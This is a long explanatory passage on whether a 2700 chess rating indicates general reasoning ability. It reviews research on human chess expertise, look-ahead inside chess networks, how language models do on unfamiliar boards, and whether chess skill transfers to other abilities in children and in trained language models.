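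Human masters use both calculation and familiar patterns. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published a study in which players thought aloud while choosing a move. Grandmasters chose better moves than strong amateurs without looking much further ahead. De Groot also showed players a game position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory, and masters put almost every piece back correctly.

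In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon compared how well players remembered real and random positions. After seeing a position from a real game for five seconds, a master correctly put back about 16 pieces from memory, an experienced amateur about eight and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed randomly, the master did no better than the beginner. Chase and Simon concluded that masters remember familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. Later experiments found that masters keep a small advantage on random boards.

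Human players rated 2700 rely partly on recognizing familiar patterns, so evidence that a program does the same doesn't by itself show that it is less analytical than a grandmaster. That also depends on how much the program calculates.

### Look-ahead inside Leela's network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Erik Jenner and his colleagues, reports evidence of look-ahead inside a Leela network that plays without search. Such a network seems to rely purely on recognition, because it never examines a later position. The one they studied has 109 million parameters in 15 layers and a Lichess rating above 2600. Like the network in Queen, it keeps a list of numbers for each square and updates the lists layer by layer.

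"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests a Leela chess network on 22,500 Lichess puzzles that it solves and a smaller Leela network doesn't, since simple rules of thumb are less likely to work on those. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook moves to h4 with checkmate. If the network calculates, it should already hold information about the rook move while it is choosing the knight move.

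To test this, Jenner and colleagues altered each position slightly, so that the best move changed but the weaker network's choice hardly did. They then ran the strong network on the original position and replaced the numbers for one square, at one layer, with those from the altered position. They measured the effect as the drop in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. In the tenth layer, replacing the numbers for the square where the third move ends lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, a drop that would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For the most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the average drop was 0.55.

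The researchers also found a component in the twelfth layer that copies information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that one link, out of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. They then trained a small classifier to read the third move's destination from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of classifier trained on a network with random weights.

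These results rule out the simplest version of the recognition view, in which a network without search only matches the current board to boards it has seen. They don't show how often the network looks ahead, because Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles, tested only those the network got right, and followed a single line of play in each. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest.

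Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the tests to longer puzzles and found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, counting each side's moves separately. The classifier's accuracy for the seventh was low, though still better than on a random network. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles for signs that the network weighs alternative lines. Disrupting the squares that mattered for one line often made it switch to the other, as expected if it compares lines. But the components involved varied with the pattern of squares in the puzzle. For example, the twelfth-layer component mattered much more when the opponent captured on the first move's square than when they didn't. That looks more like a collection of routines for particular kinds of tactic than one general search.

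Calculation and learned habit can also conflict within the same network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied, working out which move it would play if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, some earlier layer had the right move but the final output did not. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead was working. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate.

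Sandmann and colleagues blame a preference for safe play that the network learned from ordinary games. When they adjusted its internal numbers to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had lost. The adjustment also raised its success rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, though the network then failed 129 that it had solved before.

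Most of the overriding happens in the last layer, but that layer also improves the network's play overall. Sandmann and colleagues rated the network at 1670 without it and 2268 with it, on a scale anchored to an earlier rating of a Leela network. They didn't separate the preference for safe play from the layer's other effects. Still, habits of this kind probably gain far more points in ordinary positions than they lose in rare tactical ones.

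Queen reads the successive layers of a related Leela network, so it may inherit some of this look-ahead. Its disagreements with Leela's first choice can't show whether it does.

### Language models that search

Explicit search is easier to identify. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2.7-billion-parameter language model that Google DeepMind trained only on text records of chess, Connect Four, Hex and Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. Given a chess position, the model lists legal moves with a winning chance for each, which it learned to estimate from Stockfish, and then names the best move. It can also write out the position that a move leads to, but it can't hold a conversation.

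Without search, the model had a rating of 2923. Schultz and colleagues then used an ordinary program to build a search tree, in which the language model supplied the candidate moves, the resulting positions and the evaluations.

| Simulations per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| none | 2923 |
| 100 | 2988 |
| 250 | 3088 |
| 500 | 3131 |
| 1,000 | 3157 |
| 2,000 | 3209 |

From 100 simulations upwards, each doubling adds about 50 rating points. The full gain from search is 286 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 84% against the same model without search.

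This scale is anchored to CCRL's blitz ratings for Stockfish, but the model with its search tree is much too slow to play blitz. Schultz and colleagues warn that this makes the ratings of the searching versions inaccurate. Ruoss and colleagues' searchless network is also rated 2926 on this scale, well above the 2299 it earned against bots on Lichess. The differences between ratings in the table are safer to use than the ratings themselves.

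In a second method, Schultz and colleagues trained the model to write the search tree itself, without the outside program. The model trained on trees up to three levels deep, with Stockfish's evaluations, and learned to list the candidate moves, then the replies, and then carry the values back to the starting position. It produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions. Its playing strength rose as the trees grew, up to four moves wide and two levels deep. In one position the model first preferred a move to d6, but its written search led it to capture on g6, the only winning move.

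A model that works like this calculates, but the version without a search tree was already rated above 2900 on the same scale, so explicit calculation accounts for a small part of the rating. The rest isn't necessarily pattern recognition, because the network may look ahead internally, as Leela's does. The model also wasn't replaying stored positions, since about 10% of the positions in its test games were in its training data, and virtually none of those between moves 20 and 50 were.

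### Well-known, near-familiar and random positions

General-purpose models depend heavily on familiarity. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked them for the best move in 1,500 positions of three kinds:

- 500 well-known positions, each of which occurs at least 1,000 times in a Lichess database of games by strong players
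- 500 near-familiar positions, reached by ten random legal moves on each side and absent from that database
- 500 random positions, with the two kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares.

The table shows the average centipawn loss, measured with Stockfish, with the share of illegal moves in brackets. The loss is capped at 1,000 for any one move, and an illegal move counts as the full 1,000.

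| Model | Reasoning | Well-known | Near-familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | none | 648 (62.8%) | 893 (82.4%) | 989 (95.8%) |
| GPT-4o | none | 175 (14.4%) | 514 (28.0%) | 849 (67.6%) |
| GPT-5 | minimal | 56 (3.0%) | 441 (21.0%) | 838 (65.0%) |
| GPT-5 | moderate | 9 (0%) | 70 (0%) | 287 (12.4%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | lowest setting | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8.2%) | 729 (51.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | off | 35 (2.2%) | 434 (17.0%) | 830 (72.0%) |

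The GPT rows use moves that the models gave as starting and finishing squares, and the other two rows use moves in standard notation. The GPT models showed the same pattern in both notations.

Every model played worse as the positions became less familiar. On random boards, the GPT models with minimal or no reasoning played no better than a program choosing legal moves at random, even when Pleiss and colleagues left out the illegal moves. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning seems to play competently in a known opening and like a beginner on a random board, as we would expect if it recognized patterns but did not calculate.

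Loss of familiarity is not the only thing that makes the gradient steep. Random positions are harder for any player. Pleiss and colleagues also tested Leela, with two seconds of search per move, and its average loss ranged from 4 to 54 centipawns across the three kinds of position. The player to move was also in check in 54% of the random positions, compared with 0.4% of the well-known ones, and a player in check has few legal moves. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning gave an illegal move in 21.9% of the random positions that started in check and in only 0.9% of the others, so with reasoning switched on, it broke the rules almost only by overlooking a check. Claude ran into a limit on the length of its answer in 200 of the 500 random positions, and excluding those lowers its share of illegal moves from 72.0% to 54.3%.

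Pleiss and colleagues accept that people might also choose worse moves on strange boards, and they had no human players for comparison. They put more weight on the illegal moves because the rules are the same in every position, so a person who knows them should be slower on an odd board but no less accurate. They cite an experiment by Eyal Reingold and Heather Sheridan, where experts and novices looked for double checks on boards that used unfamiliar letters in place of the usual piece symbols. Both groups slowed down, but their error rates stayed below 1%. The comparison is rough, because spotting a double check is much easier than choosing a legal move from a line of text.

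### What reasoning adds

The rows for GPT-5 differ only in how long the model reasoned. In near-familiar positions, moderate reasoning cut the average loss from 441 to 70 centipawns and eliminated illegal moves. The model can't have looked these positions up, so the improvement is the strongest evidence in the study that a general-purpose model can calculate.

Pleiss and colleagues argue instead that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization, because 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of it reduced the loss by 22.5% in well-known positions, 7.2% in near-familiar ones and 3.8% in random ones. But they calculated these figures by dividing the total reduction by the number of tokens, and GPT-5 wrote 3,426 tokens on average for a well-known position and 16,953 for a random one. A loss can't fall by more than 100%, so the highest possible figure for random positions was 5.9% per 1,000 tokens.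 The measure would therefore have been much lower for random positions than for well-known ones even if reasoning had removed every error.

The total reductions of 77%, 85% and 65% don't show that reasoning fails as positions become less familiar. Reasoning was still not enough on random boards, where GPT-5 lost the equivalent of nearly three pawns a move.

Low reasoning settings therefore understate what these models can do, as they did for Gemini 3 Pro on the Lichess Classical list. Pleiss and colleagues used the lowest available settings for Gemini and Claude, and did not test any model above a moderate setting. The models they tested were also well short of 2700, so the study is better evidence of how weak players fail than of how very strong ones succeed.

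### Puzzle training and turned boards

Chess-trained language models raise the same doubt, because recognizing a pattern may be enough to solve a puzzle that seems to require calculation. Wen and colleagues tried to test the two separately in their benchmark, with 600 questions on spotting motifs such as pins and forks and 900 on finding the best move in a tactical puzzle, but recognition can help with the puzzles too.

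In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained KinGPT, a language model with only 25 million parameters, on positions paired with their best moves, mostly from 13.3 million Lichess puzzles. On 300 puzzles with a forced checkmate in one, two or three moves, KinGPT found the best move in 84.6% of the positions. ChessGPT, a three-billion-parameter model that other researchers trained on chess games, books and websites, found it in 27.9%. KinGPT also beat C1-4B on puzzles covering 20 themes. Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains such models' impressive scores.

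The comparison shows that a high puzzle score needs very little general ability. The claim about pattern-matching is weaker. KinGPT wasn't repeating stored answers, because Tang removed the test positions from the training data, and nobody has examined its internals for the kind of look-ahead found in Leela.

A version of KinGPT trained on positions from Stockfish's games instead of puzzles gives better evidence of dependence on familiar material. It found the best move in 2.2% of the test positions and gave a legal move in 28.3%. But it had seen about 55,000 positions, roughly 240 times fewer than the puzzle version, so either the amount or the kind of training data may explain the failure.

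Another way to test for calculation is to change how a position looks without changing its value. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six general-purpose models to evaluate positions in centipawns, and then transformed copies of them. One transformation rotated boards without pawns by 180 degrees. Only pawns are limited to moving in one direction, so the rotation preserves the position's value, apart from any right to castle. Hu and colleagues kept only pairs that Stockfish scored almost equally.

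Each of the six models scored the two versions within 300 centipawns of each other in at most 10.6% of the 500 pairs. GPT-5.1 gave ordinary scores to both versions in 366 pairs, and the two scores differed by more than 300 centipawns in 352 of them. The models refused to evaluate 1,367 turned positions, and their responses nearly always called the position illegal. In 818 cases, the response wrongly stated that one side had more than one king.

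These answers suggest that the models misread the board before any analysis. In 444 of the 500 turned positions, the white king stood on one of the two rows farthest from White's usual side, which is rare in the games a model would have been trained on. Left-right mirroring, which leaves each piece on its row, caused much less trouble, and the best three models gave consistent scores to 71% to 76% of mirrored pairs. Familiarity therefore matters even for identifying where the pieces stand.

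Five of the six models ran without reasoning, and the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was one of the least accurate, so the test doesn't show how a strong model would do with plenty of time. Hu and colleagues describe earlier work in which the chess engine Stockfish also gave different scores to equivalent positions when it searched only ten plies ahead. A later study found that Stockfish became much more consistent when it searched deeper. If language models also become more consistent when they calculate more, then the models without reasoning failed the test because they hardly calculated.

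### Whether a collapse on odd boards shows recall

A bad result on a random board doesn't show that a player's ordinary moves come from memory. Calculation starts from candidate moves, and strong players choose their candidates by recognition. Without familiar patterns, a person has to consider more moves and has less idea of where each line is heading, so the calculation gets worse even though the ability to calculate is unchanged. The master in Chase and Simon's study could not remember a scrambled board, but he was still a stronger player than a beginner.

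Chess networks also handle strange positions much better than the general-purpose models. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a searchless network with 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish's best move, using about 526 million positions. They removed every position in which a side had a third knight, two bishops on squares of the same color, or another combination that arises only when a pawn promotes.

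On puzzles with such positions, the network still gave a legal move 99.6% of the time and completely solved 54.7%, compared with 58.8% of ordinary puzzles. All four of its illegal moves involved a pinned piece. On extreme boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal, but only 2.0% matched Stockfish's first choice. The rules it had learned carried over to new boards, but its judgment of good moves carried over only to moderately new ones. Schultz and colleagues' model also made legal moves 99.6% of the time on randomly generated boards.

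Learning from examples therefore does not necessarily lead a model to break the rules on an unfamiliar board. The general-purpose models' illegal moves probably come more from how they read a line of text as a board than from how they choose moves.

Chess960 is a milder test, because the game is unfamiliar only at the start. Mészáros and colleagues had their network play five weak versions of Stockfish. It rated 105 points above their average in ordinary chess and 132 points below it in Chess960. Stockfish searches the same way in both games, so the shuffled starting position does not weaken it. On Lichess, however, the network's rating was about the same in Chess960 (1571) as in ordinary fast games (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that its human opponents lost as much as it did, because they also rely on memorized openings and familiar patterns. A network's drop in an unfamiliar game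 can thus be much larger than an engine's but similar to a human's.

### An experiment at the 2700 level

Schultz and colleagues come closest to testing how much very strong players rely on familiar patterns, because they held tournaments in both chess and Chess960. Ruoss and colleagues' searchless network, which learned only from ordinary games, lost between 78 and 127 points in Chess960 relative to Stockfish at skill levels 5 to 19. Schultz and colleagues' own model, which had trained on Chess960, lost between 5 and 54. Unfamiliar starting positions therefore lowered the first network's rating by roughly 100 points out of about 2900. It kept most of its strength, but Chess960 games soon reach ordinary-looking middlegames, so the test removes only part of what is familiar.

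A sharper experiment would use pairs of nearly identical positions that need different moves. In the first, a well-known sacrifice wins. In the second, one pawn or piece is on a different square, and the sacrifice fails because of a reply several moves later. A player who relies on resemblance will tend to sacrifice in both, while one who calculates will notice the reply. Jenner and colleagues' method of altering positions could produce such pairs automatically, since it searches for small changes that reverse a strong network's choice but leave a weak network's choice unchanged.

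The pairs should vary in whether the refuting reply comes after three, five, seven or more plies, and their positions should range from common openings to rare ones that could still arise in a game. Pleiss and colleagues recommend matching rare positions with common ones for material and number of legal moves. They also recommend comparing the model with humans and letting it choose from a complete list of legal moves, so that errors in reading the board don't count as errors of judgment.

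The players could be Queen, a Leela network without search, Schultz and colleagues' model with and without its tree, and human players with Lichess ratings near 2700. Stockfish limited to between 1,000 and 3,000 nodes per move would be a player of similar strength that is known to calculate, and its errors would show how hard each pair is.

If a system calculates, its accuracy should fall as the refutation gets longer, rise when it has more time or searches more nodes, and depend little on how common the position is. If it mostly recognizes familiar patterns, extra time should help little, and accuracy should fall as positions become rarer, even when the refutation is only three plies long. Grandmasters would probably fall somewhere between, and their results would show how much a player can depend on familiar positions and still earn a human rating of 2700.

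## Whether chess skill goes with other abilities

Treating a 2700 rating as a sign of general analytical ability assumes a link between chess and other kinds of reasoning. Better chess players might also tend to be better at other kinds of reasoning, for whatever reason, or getting better at chess might itself improve those other skills.

Forecasting other abilities from chess skill requires only a correlation between them. A strong player's rating can be a sign of intelligence even if playing chess doesn't make anyone more intelligent. But a correlation found in people depends on how people become good at chess, and machines become good at it in other ways, so it may not hold for them.

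### Cognitive ability and chess skill in people

Psychologists have long argued about whether strong chess players are unusually intelligent. Anders Ericsson, who studied how experts acquire their skills, wrote with two colleagues in 2007 that IQ and expert performance in chess were unrelated. Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues tested such claims in *The Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill* (2016) by averaging the correlations between chess skill and several kinds of ability across 19 studies with a total of 1,779 participants. A correlation of 0 means there is no linear relationship, and a correlation of 1 means there is a perfect one. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other predicts.

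| Ability | Correlation with chess skill | Variation predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) | 0.24 | 6% |
| Knowledge and comprehension | 0.22 | 5% |
| Short-term memory | 0.25 | 6% |
| Processing speed | 0.24 | 6% |
| Full IQ tests | 0.10 | 1% |

Fluid reasoning is the closest of these to general analytical ability. The figure for full IQ tests comes from only six results, and one, from an elite group of young players, was −0.51. Without that group, the average rises to 0.24, in line with the other rows.

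Burgoyne and colleagues also sorted the tests by content. The correlation with chess skill was 0.35 for numerical ability, 0.19 for verbal ability, and only 0.13 for visuospatial ability, although chess looks like a spatial game.

The link with fluid reasoning was weaker among adults and experienced players:

| Group | Correlation between fluid reasoning and chess skill |
|---|---|
| Under 18 | 0.32 |
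| Adults | 0.11 |
| Players without a rating | 0.32 |
| Players with a rating | 0.14 |
| Groups with an average rating below 2000 | 0.10 |
| Groups with an average rating of 2000 or above | −0.10 |

The difference between the last two rows could easily be chance. The differences by age and by rating are too large to be chance, but the two can't be separated, because every adult in the data had a rating and most of the children didn't. The studies also measured skill by rating for rated players, but gave nearly all the others a chess test, such as choosing the best next move. For a beginner, such a test may partly measure reasoning, which would raise the correlation.

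Ericsson's explanation was that experts acquire specialised skills, such as chess masters' memory for familiar groups of pieces, that gradually make general ability unnecessary. If he was right, a 2700 rating would be weaker evidence of a player's general ability than a good result in a school tournament.

### How selection weakens a correlation

Another explanation is that rated players are too similar in strength for the correlation to show. Height helps in basketball, but among professionals, who are nearly all tall, it is a poor guide to who plays best. If the correlation among all players is *r*, and a group's ratings have a spread (standard deviation) *u* times that of all players, the correlation within the group is roughly

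r(group) = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Suppose the correlation among all players is 0.24 and their ratings have a standard deviation of 200 points. Ratings above 2700 span little more than 100 points, so their standard deviation might be 30, which makes *u* 0.15. The formula then gives a correlation of 0.04. A study of elite players would find almost no correlation even if fluid reasoning mattered as much to them as to everyone else.

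The formula also works in reverse. The ratings in Burgoyne and colleagues' samples had an average standard deviation of 148, which they compared with 200 for the Elo system. Correcting for this difference raises the correlation among rated players from 0.14 to only 0.19, well below the 0.32 among unrated players. But if all chess players, including beginners, had a standard deviation of 400, the corrected correlation would be 0.36. Selection could therefore explain the whole gap or a small part of it, depending on which players count as the full population.

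### What a 2700 rating predicts about a person

These figures allow a rough estimate of a 2700 player's IQ. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess players score about half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points, higher on cognitive tests than people who don't play. About one active FIDE player in 9,000 is rated 2700 or higher, which on a bell curve is 3.7 standard deviations above average. Multiplying 3.7 by the correlation gives the expected advantage over other players, which is 0.9 standard deviations, or 13 IQ points, with the overall correlation of 0.24, and six points with the 0.11 found among adults.

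The expected IQ of a 2700 player is therefore somewhere around 114 to 121, compared with a general average of 100. About one person in six scores 115 or more. The uncertainty for any one player is large, about 29 points either way.

The estimate extrapolates beyond the evidence, because the highest-rated participant in the studies that recorded Elo ratings had a rating of 2607. It still shows that we can infer little about general ability from a chess rating, even in people, since an extremely rare rating of 2700 doesn't predict similarly rare ability in other kinds of thinking.

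### Whether learning chess improves other skills

The correlation between chess skill and other abilities could arise because chess improves those abilities or because people who already have them are more likely to take up the game and keep playing. Psychologists use the term "far transfer" for the effect of learning one thing on a loosely related one, such as a gain in mathematics from chess lessons. Near transfer, between closely related skills such as driving two different cars, is common.

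Sala and Gobet reviewed studies that compared children who were taught chess with other children. The review covered 24 studies with 5,221 participants, according to *Beyond the 64 Squares*. The table gives the average advantage of the children who learned chess, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Advantage of the chess groups | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.38 | 0.23 to 0.53 |
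| Literacy | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.37 |
| Cognitive ability | 0.33 | 0.13 to 0.53 |

An advantage of 0.38 would move an average pupil to about the 65th percentile. Sala and Gobet nevertheless doubted that chess was the cause. In most of the studies, the comparison children continued with their usual lessons, and children who get a new activity and an enthusiastic teacher may do better whatever the activity is. Only one chess study gave the comparison group an alternative activity, and its effect was 0.10.

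Reviews of other kinds of training support their doubts. Music lessons had an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations when the comparison group did nothing special, and 0.03 when it did another activity. For memory training the figures were 0.18 and 0.05. Memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks, by about 0.45 standard deviations with either kind of comparison, as one would expect if training reliably transfers only to similar tasks.

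The largest test of chess lessons was a randomised trial in 100 English primary schools with 4,009 pupils, described in *Chess in Schools* (Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues, 2016). During the 2013–14 school year, nine- and ten-year-olds in the chess schools received 30 hours of lessons from experienced players, usually in place of music or physical education. According to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Chess in schools and community*, the hypothesis was that the lessons would raise mathematics scores at the end of the following school year. Because of that delay, a short burst of enthusiasm would not count as a gain.

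Jerrim and colleagues found no evidence that chess lessons improved children's mathematics, reading or science. Children from poorer families, whom they analysed separately, didn't benefit either. The journal article on the trial, *Does teaching children how to play cognitively demanding games improve their educational attainment?* (2017), contrasts this result with the positive findings of weaker studies.

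The trial was large enough to detect an effect like the one in the review. If 15% of the variation in scores lies between schools, the standard error of the effect is about 0.08, so any estimate above 0.16 would have been statistically significant. The estimate was not significant, so it must have been lower than that. Even with the margin of error added, the effect would be at most about 0.32, which is below the average of 0.38 in the earlier studies.

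School staff nevertheless thought the lessons had improved pupils' skills and behaviour, and half of the pupils said they liked the lessons a lot.

Lessons that teach mathematics through chess might do better. *Can Chess Improve Math Skills?*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes a trial in 42 classrooms at four American schools with many low-income pupils. The chess classes had 32 weekly lessons that explicitly linked chess to patterns, geometry and graphs. The effect had a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold for significance. A positive result would partly reflect the mathematics in the lessons, so it would be weak evidence about the effect of chess itself.

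Thirty hours is also far less than a professional player's training, and no one has randomly assigned children to train that much, so the trials can't rule out that many years of chess would sharpen a person's thinking. Until someone shows that, the simplest explanation for why chess skill goes with general ability in people is that abler people are more likely to take up chess and do well at it.

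That explanation doesn't apply to a chess engine, because nobody chose Stockfish from a population of programs with varying general ability. A general-purpose language model is closer to the human case, but whether chess skill goes with other abilities in such models has to be tested separately.

### An old model that outplayed its successors

GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which OpenAI released in 2023, is the clearest counterexample to the idea that chess skill goes with other abilities. Early tests put its chess rating at about 1750 to 1800. It still ranks above GPT-5.6 Sol, o3 and GPT-5.5 on the Lichess Classical list, though all three are far better at mathematics and programming. Several 2026 models have passed it, including Gemini 4 Carbon.

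Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, discusses experiments by the blogger Dynomight, who found that most language models played chess terribly but one played well. Willison quotes OpenAI's description of that model as having capabilities similar to those of the GPT-3 era.

The training data probably account for much of its strength. Willison points to a passage on GPT-4's data in a 2023 OpenAI paper. The data included chess games written as lists of moves, all by players with an Elo rating of 1800 or higher. If nearly every game a language model trains on is by players this strong, the most likely next move is one that such a player would make. A model trained on all the games on the internet would also imitate the many weak players.

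The model's rating of around 1800 fits this explanation, as does the fact that only OpenAI's models played well at the time. However, the passage describes GPT-4, not GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, so it is only an assumption that the older model had similar data. The passage also gives no rating scale for the 1800 figure.

Dynomight attributes the worse play of GPT-4's successors to the chat format. Data alone can't explain it. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct continues a text, so when given a list of moves, it tends to add another. Chat models are designed for conversation, and presenting the game as one makes the input less like the text from which they learned chess.

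Dynomight tested this by changing the instructions to GPT-4o. Giving it three examples of correct answers helped a great deal, and so did having it repeat all the previous moves before adding its own. Together, these changes made it almost as good as the older model. On the Lichess Classical list, which presents the game differently, GPT-4o is weaker than the random mover. The network therefore already had the skill, and its rating depended on whether the prompt elicited it.

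A model can reach a rating of 1800 by imitating good players, and a model with that ability can still get a very low rating. Neither rating is much evidence of how well a model reasons about other subjects.

### Comparing the models of 2026

General-purpose models can now prove new theorems and write large, complicated programs, but the best of them at chess plays only about as well as a strong club player.

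This imbalance looks odd partly because people expect a brilliant mathematician to be brilliant at chess. In Burgoyne and colleagues' data, the correlation between numerical ability and chess skill is 0.35. Someone three standard deviations above average in numerical ability would therefore be only about one standard deviation above average at chess, which is enough to beat most casual players but far below 2700. Current models are much less unusual by that standard, although a person with such a gap has generally studied chess far less than a model has read about it.

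Across models, chess and other abilities do rise together to some extent. In Liu and colleagues' ChessArena test, models that reason at length took the top places on the leaderboard, just as they lead on tests of mathematics. But chess separates these models far more than one would expect from their general ability. The test gave each model 1,008 Lichess puzzles, and a model had to find every move of the solution:

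| Player | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Stockfish | 98.4% |
| Maia-1100 | 74.6% |
| o3 | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 8.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.2% |

OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek released the three reasoning models in the table within four months of one another in early 2025. The best of them solved four times as many puzzles as the second best, but Maia-1100, which can only play chess, solved more than any of them.

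A correlation between chess ratings and other test scores could be misleading, because models have improved at nearly everything since 2023. A list that mixes old and new models would show a high correlation between almost any two skills, just as height correlates with vocabulary among children of different ages. A more useful calculation would compare models released at about the same time and run with the same amount of reasoning. It would also have to allow for how much chess each developer put in the training data, which most companies don't disclose.

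### What chess training taught a language model

Developers can teach a language model chess and test it on other things, as the English trial did with children. Liu and colleagues ran this kind of experiment with Qwen3-8B. They trained it on chess examples taken from text about the game and from analyses that other models had written during ChessArena games, then rewarded it for legal and strong moves.

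Of the gains they reported outside chess, the detailed scores clearly support only the one in logic. All figures are percentages.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | CruxEval (working out what code does) | DROP (reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.9 | 25.2 | 18.6 | 73.3 | 85.2 |
| Chess examples only | 30.4 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 68.0 | 82.8 |
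| Chess examples, then chess rewards | 48.0 | 25.2 | 19.3 | 72.3 | 83.6 |
| Chess examples, then mathematics rewards | 42.4 | 25.2 | 19.7 | 73.3 | 84.1 |
| Mathematics rewards only | 28.0 | 25.2 | 21.3 | 77.5 | 85.5 |

The fully trained chess model has the same programming score as the original. Versions that received a mixture of chess, mathematics and programming rewards scored up to 30.5 on LiveCodeBench, which is 40 correct answers out of 131, compared with 33 for the original. This gain is small and could be chance. The mathematics score rose by 0.7 points on AIME, or about a fifth of one of its 30 problems. Reading scores fell slightly.

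Chess training did improve the model's performance on logic puzzles. Each ZebraLogic puzzle describes a row of houses and gives clues, such as "Eric is the teacher", from which the solver has to work out who lives where. After the training, the model's score rose from 70.3% to 92.2% on small puzzles, from 12.1% to 55.4% on medium ones, and from 0% to 14.5% on large ones.

In the table, training with mathematics rewards alone added two points, so practice at getting right answers isn't enough to explain the gain. The chess examples added 4.5 points. The large gains came when the model trained on the chess examples first and then with rewards, and mathematics rewards worked almost as well as chess rewards at that stage. The examples seem to have taught the model a way of working that rewards in either subject could strengthen.

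Liu and colleagues found that the trained model set out its steps more systematically and checked its solution at the end, but this may have little to do with chess. Qwen3-8B has a mode in which it reasons at length before answering, and they ran every version with this mode off because they had trained the chess model that way. The training may therefore have restored careful reasoning that was lost when the mode was turned off. A version trained on equally careful examples from another subject, such as law or cooking, would show whether chess mattered, but the study doesn't include one.

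Logic puzzles also resemble chess, since both involve listing the possibilities, ruling some out and checking what remains. Transfer between the two is therefore closer to near transfer than to far transfer, in the terms used in research on people.

It isn't even clear how well the model learned to analyse chess. When it was given a list of legal moves, training raised its rating in the test's own pool from 1335 to 1776. Without the list, the trained model was rated 1472, below a player that moves at random (1524). Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may still depend on memorization.

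### What reinforcement learning failed to teach

The opposite question is whether general reasoning carries over to chess. Training by reward has made language models much better at mathematics, and Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried it on chess in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* They trained two Qwen2.5 models and a Llama 3.1 model, with three to eight billion parameters, on about 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. Each model wrote several answers for a position, and training made the better answers more likely.

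Hwang and colleagues compared two rewards. One gave a point only for the best move. The other used Ruoss and colleagues' searchless network to score every move by its chance of winning, so a model got partial credit for a reasonable second choice. Partial credit generally worked better, and rewarding only the best move failed completely for two of the three models. Even the best results levelled off at 25% to 30% of puzzles solved, which Hwang and colleagues compare with 66.5% for a system rated 1800.

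They then tested whether the models needed better examples of reasoning. They trained two of the models on 1,000 analyses written by o3 and repeated the reward training. The models wrote fuller analyses but did not choose better moves, and the Llama model got worse.

The models did poorly on two simpler tests. In the first, they received a position and up to five legal moves and had to write out the resulting position. All of them scored 0.0%. In the second, they had to choose the better of two moves. The best score was 53.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the models knew too little about chess for reward training to help, and that such training mostly strengthens what a model already learned from its original data.

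The first test counts a single misplaced piece as a complete failure, so models that scored 0.0% may still have known something about the board. The models were also small, and 19,200 positions is not many. Much stronger reasoning models have since learned to play reasonable chess, though how much chess their training included is unknown. The study still shows that a method can produce good mathematics without producing good chess.

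With enough chess data, a small model can play well without reasoning. Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model on positions from a set of 15 billion, each labelled with Stockfish's best move. Training raised the share of positions in which the model found that move from 0.6% to 58%, and its estimated rating was 2630 against Stockfish set to reduced strength. The training scored only the move, so it did not reward improvement at anything else.

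Heavy chess training can harm other abilities. Hwang and colleagues describe ChessLLM, which reached a rating of 1788 after training on a vast number of complete games, and warn that such training can turn a model's ordinary answers into fragments of chess notation. After training on chess examples, Liu and colleagues' model scored about five points lower at working out what code does, though it recovered nearly all of the loss in the next stage of training.

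### What a rating adds to a forecast

A rating changes a forecast of a model's other abilities only if strong reasoners and weak ones are likely to have different ratings. In terms of odds, meaning the chance that a model is a strong general reasoner divided by the chance that it isn't,

odds after seeing the rating = odds before × P(rating if strong) / P(rating if weak)

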